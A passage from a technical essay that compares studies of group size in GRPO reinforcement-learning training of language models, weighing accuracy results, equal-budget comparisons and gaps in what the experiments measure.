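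Kim also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04. On a half-solved question, the average reward gradient from a group of eight is 1.86 times the gradient from a pair, but the penalty is the same for both, so relative to the reward gradient it is nearly twice as strong for pairs. The median baseline's very large advantages would far outweigh the penalty, which could be part of why that baseline helped pairs most.

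Kim's models trained on pairs probably lost accuracy mainly because they trained less, not because comparing two answers taught them something wrong. Repeating the runs with four times the learning rate and a weaker penalty would test this.

Undertraining doesn't explain every bad result with pairs. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Groups of four did better than pairs, and groups of eight did only marginally better than groups of four. Here the model trained with pairs moved further from the reference model, and its training objective fluctuated more. Each step took more compute with larger groups, so training with pairs apparently took steps of the same size from fewer rollouts, and more of the movement was noise. Lian also found that a penalty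 weight of 0.04 significantly lowered accuracy compared with weights of 0.0075 and 0.01, which supports the suspicion about Kim's setting.

### What to hold equal

A larger group always changes something else as well. If the trainer keeps the prompts, the rollouts increase. If the trainer keeps the rollouts, either the prompts per update or the number of updates must fall. These choices answer different questions:

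| Held equal | What changes with larger groups | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and passes through the data | More rollouts, often more updates | What do extra answers to each question buy? |
| Prompts and updates | More rollouts per update | How much does a less noisy update help? |
| Rollouts and updates | Fewer prompts per update | How should a trainer divide a batch? |
| Total rollouts only | Usually fewer, larger updates | How should a trainer spend a generation budget? |
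| Training time | Depends on the hardware | Which setting is best on these machines? |

The comparison by Wu and colleagues belongs in the first row. It shows that most of the extra rollouts in groups of 16 added little, provided the learning rate makes up for the lost updates. It doesn't show that pairs would beat groups of 16 with the same number of rollouts, because pairs would have needed 80 passes through the data instead of ten to match that number.

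*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) is a clean example of the second row. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K for 300 updates at every group size, with four prompts in each batch. Accuracy was 52.8 percent with groups of eight, 54.2 with 16, 54.8 with 32 and 55.3 with 128. The last run generated 16 times as many rollouts as the first and scored 2.5 points higher, a gain no larger than the standard error of 2.5 to 3.5 points that the researchers give for a single score. The scores are also oddly low for this test, where Kim's 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 84.5 percent, so the set-up may not represent ordinary training well. In a later, firmer comparison, the researchers trained all the parameters of a stronger mathematics model with three random seeds, and groups of 32 scored 88.5 ± 0.3 percent against 86.1 ± 0.4 for groups of eight.

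Most published comparisons are brief checks of a setting the researchers had already chosen, and they usually show returns diminishing somewhere between five and eight answers per group. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to reason about images. Moving from groups of five to eight raised its score by 1.0 point, while groups of 12 scored 0.1 lower than groups of eight and groups of 16 scored 0.2 higher. In *Search-E1*, moving from five to eight raised the score by 0.1 points and increased training time by 46 percent. In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), by contrast, accuracy on MATH kept rising as groups grew from three to five, seven and nine. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, three group sizes had nearly identical average scores, but moving from groups of four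 to 32 raised the score on one test by 1.4 points and lowered it on another by 1.1.

### Equal numbers of rollouts

Zhou and colleagues fixed both the number of updates and the rollouts per update, so larger groups used fewer prompts per update. With 1,024 rollouts per update, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K did best with groups of 32 at every checkpoint but the first. They trained five models at each group size from 4 to 128, more than most studies train, and most of the differences were still not statistically significant.

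They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH once at each size, with three different budgets per update:

| Rollouts per update | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ | $G=64$ | $G=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| 4,096 | 76.9% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best group size is mostly 64 and that larger models may benefit from larger groups, but the table hardly supports a ranking. In the first row, groups of four beat groups of eight by nearly two points and also beat groups of 32, which doesn't fit a smooth relationship between size and accuracy. In the last row, all six sizes are within 0.9 points of each other. The safer reading is that, once a batch is large, dividing it into groups of four or of 128 makes little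 difference to accuracy on these questions.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect by letting the number of updates vary. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with a right-or-wrong reward and groups of 8 to 2,048 rollouts. They measured the budget in total rollouts, which is prompts per update times group size times updates. With 32 prompts per update, runs with small groups improved quickly and then leveled off, while runs with larger groups improved more slowly at first but ended higher. The best group size therefore grew with the budget. It stopped growing at about 512 on questions that the starting model solved 30 to 60 percent of the time, and at a smaller size on questions that model almost never solved.

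*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the same crossover with 7-billion-parameter models and groups of 4 to 32. Small groups did better on a small computing budget, but large groups overtook them as the budget grew. A comparison that stops early will therefore tend to favor small groups, even though large groups would do better if training ran until progress stalled.

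With 32 prompts per update, a larger group also means a larger batch, so batch size could explain the differences between group sizes. Cheng and colleagues tested this by varying the number of prompts while keeping the group size fixed. On the easier questions, this changed the validation reward by 1.9 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for changes in group size. On the hard questions, the figures were much closer, at 2.2 and 3.1 percent.

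Their explanation is that questions interfere with each other. With groups of eight, the model improved a great deal on some questions but ended up failing others it had been able to solve. With groups of 128 and the same number of rollouts, progress was more even. Part of this may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives very hard questions extra weight in large groups. A question the model has begun to fail would then have more influence on the next update. The division can't be the whole explanation, though, because Cheng and colleagues also found that larger groups did better under PPO, which doesn't use it.

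*BroRL* (2025) tested a much larger group on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through 3,000 updates and had nearly stopped improving. One version continued with groups of 16 and the other switched to groups of 512. At about the same number of generated rollouts the scores were:

| | Groups of 16 | Groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Further updates | 535 | 107 |
| Rollouts generated | 10.4 million | 11.2 million |
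| Time | 133.8 hours | 98.1 hours |
| Mathematics | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| Code | 52.7 | 53.3 |
| Logic puzzles and similar tasks | 61.5 | 62.7 |

With equal training time, the version trained with groups of 512 led the version with groups of 16 by 0.33 percentage points in single-attempt accuracy on more than 10,000 test questions. The lead is statistically solid but very small, and it has two ordinary explanations. Generation ran twice as fast with 512 answers to each prompt, because the hardware could reuse more of its work. And after the trainer discarded groups whose answers all received the same reward, 62 percent of the rollouts remained usable, against 41 percent with groups of 16, so the version with large groups trained on about 60 percent more rollouts. *BroRL* also proposes that small groups leave too many possible answers unsampled, but these scores can't separate that effect from the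 other two. The method divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of GRPO's within-group division at that size.

None of these equal-budget studies tested pairs. The smallest groups had four answers in two of them, eight in another and 16 in *BroRL*.

### When the group doesn't share a prompt

*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO usually did better with groups of eight than with groups of 16 to 128. It tested five standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated humanoid walk. Each run lasted a million simulated time steps, and each setting had ten random seeds. Larger groups allow fewer updates in a million steps, but groups of eight mostly kept their advantage after equal numbers of updates.

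A control problem has no prompt, so de Oliveira and colleagues grouped attempts that ran in parallel from different random starting states. An attempt can then score above its group's average because it had an easier start. They suggest that adding more such attempts makes the comparison less coherent. This reason for preferring small groups doesn't apply to language models, because the attempts in each group share a prompt.

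The study is still unusual in using graded rewards. Balancing longer or walking farther earns a higher reward, and GRPO's division can distort the differences between these rewards, as in the essay example. But the smallest group had eight members, and the study reports only the average return, which could be the same for a policy that walks steadily and one that alternates between sprinting and falling.

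### What the runs leave unmeasured

Nearly all of these experiments train models of 8 billion parameters or fewer on questions with a checkable answer, and report accuracy. Pairs lose the least information in this setting, because right-or-wrong rewards have no margins to discard. The theory therefore predicts the success that Wu and colleagues found with pairs, and their result is almost no evidence about training on a judge's scores.

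A few runs were measured by more than a single accuracy figure. Cheng and colleagues recorded how often at least one of four answers was correct and how often all four were. On easier questions, larger groups mainly increased the share that the model answered correctly all four times. On hard questions, they mainly increased the share it answered correctly at least once. On questions that the starting model had failed 128 times in a row, models trained with larger groups solved more questions at least once, but their consistency and average score were lower. These differences are in behavior as well as skill, although the reward was still binary.

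*Prism-GRPO* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of how a secondary reward interacts with group size. It trains models that control robots and adds a reward for movement quality, so that groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails no longer tie. With 512 rollouts per update, the extra reward helped most in groups of eight, less in groups of 16, and hardly at all in groups of 32. We would expect this pattern if secondary rewards act mainly by breaking ties, which are more common in small groups. The researchers wanted this secondary reward, but an unwanted preference in the scorer could break the same ties, and the experiment gives no reason to think its effect would be weaker.

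In Lian's experiments, training on pairs of answers with the DAPO objective and no KL penalty produced noticeably shorter answers than training on larger groups or on pairs with a penalty, and scores were poor. Lian attributes the failure to drift from the starting model. The reward also included a format term, which decides between two answers that are equally right or wrong, so the model may have drifted toward answers that this term favored. Lian's figures don't distinguish this from undirected drift. Answers under GRPO also became shorter as the penalty weakened, and some omitted the reasoning altogether, but GRPO's division by answer length could explain that.

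Kim's paper includes an experiment that rewards format as well as correctness at group sizes of two, four and eight. It would have been useful, but the caption labels the numbers as placeholders, so they aren't evidence.

The best experiment on calibration is still Bereket and Leskovec's, but its language model always trained with groups of four, so it can't show how overconfidence changes with group size. The tournament experiments with travel plans and research reports used graded judgments, but each compared ranking methods at a single group size. None of these studies compares group sizes for their effect on risk-taking, tone, flattery or hedging. In particular, none compares pairs with larger groups under a learned reward model or a judge, where the predicted differences are largest.

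Some of this could be tested without new training runs. Wu and colleagues already have models trained on the same questions with pairs and with groups of 16. Anyone with access to both could look for side effects of group size under binary rewards by comparing the length of the models' answers, how often they hedge, and how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Studying graded rewards would require new runs that save the answers themselves, because a reward curve can't show whether the model improved its usual answers or stopped producing its best ones.
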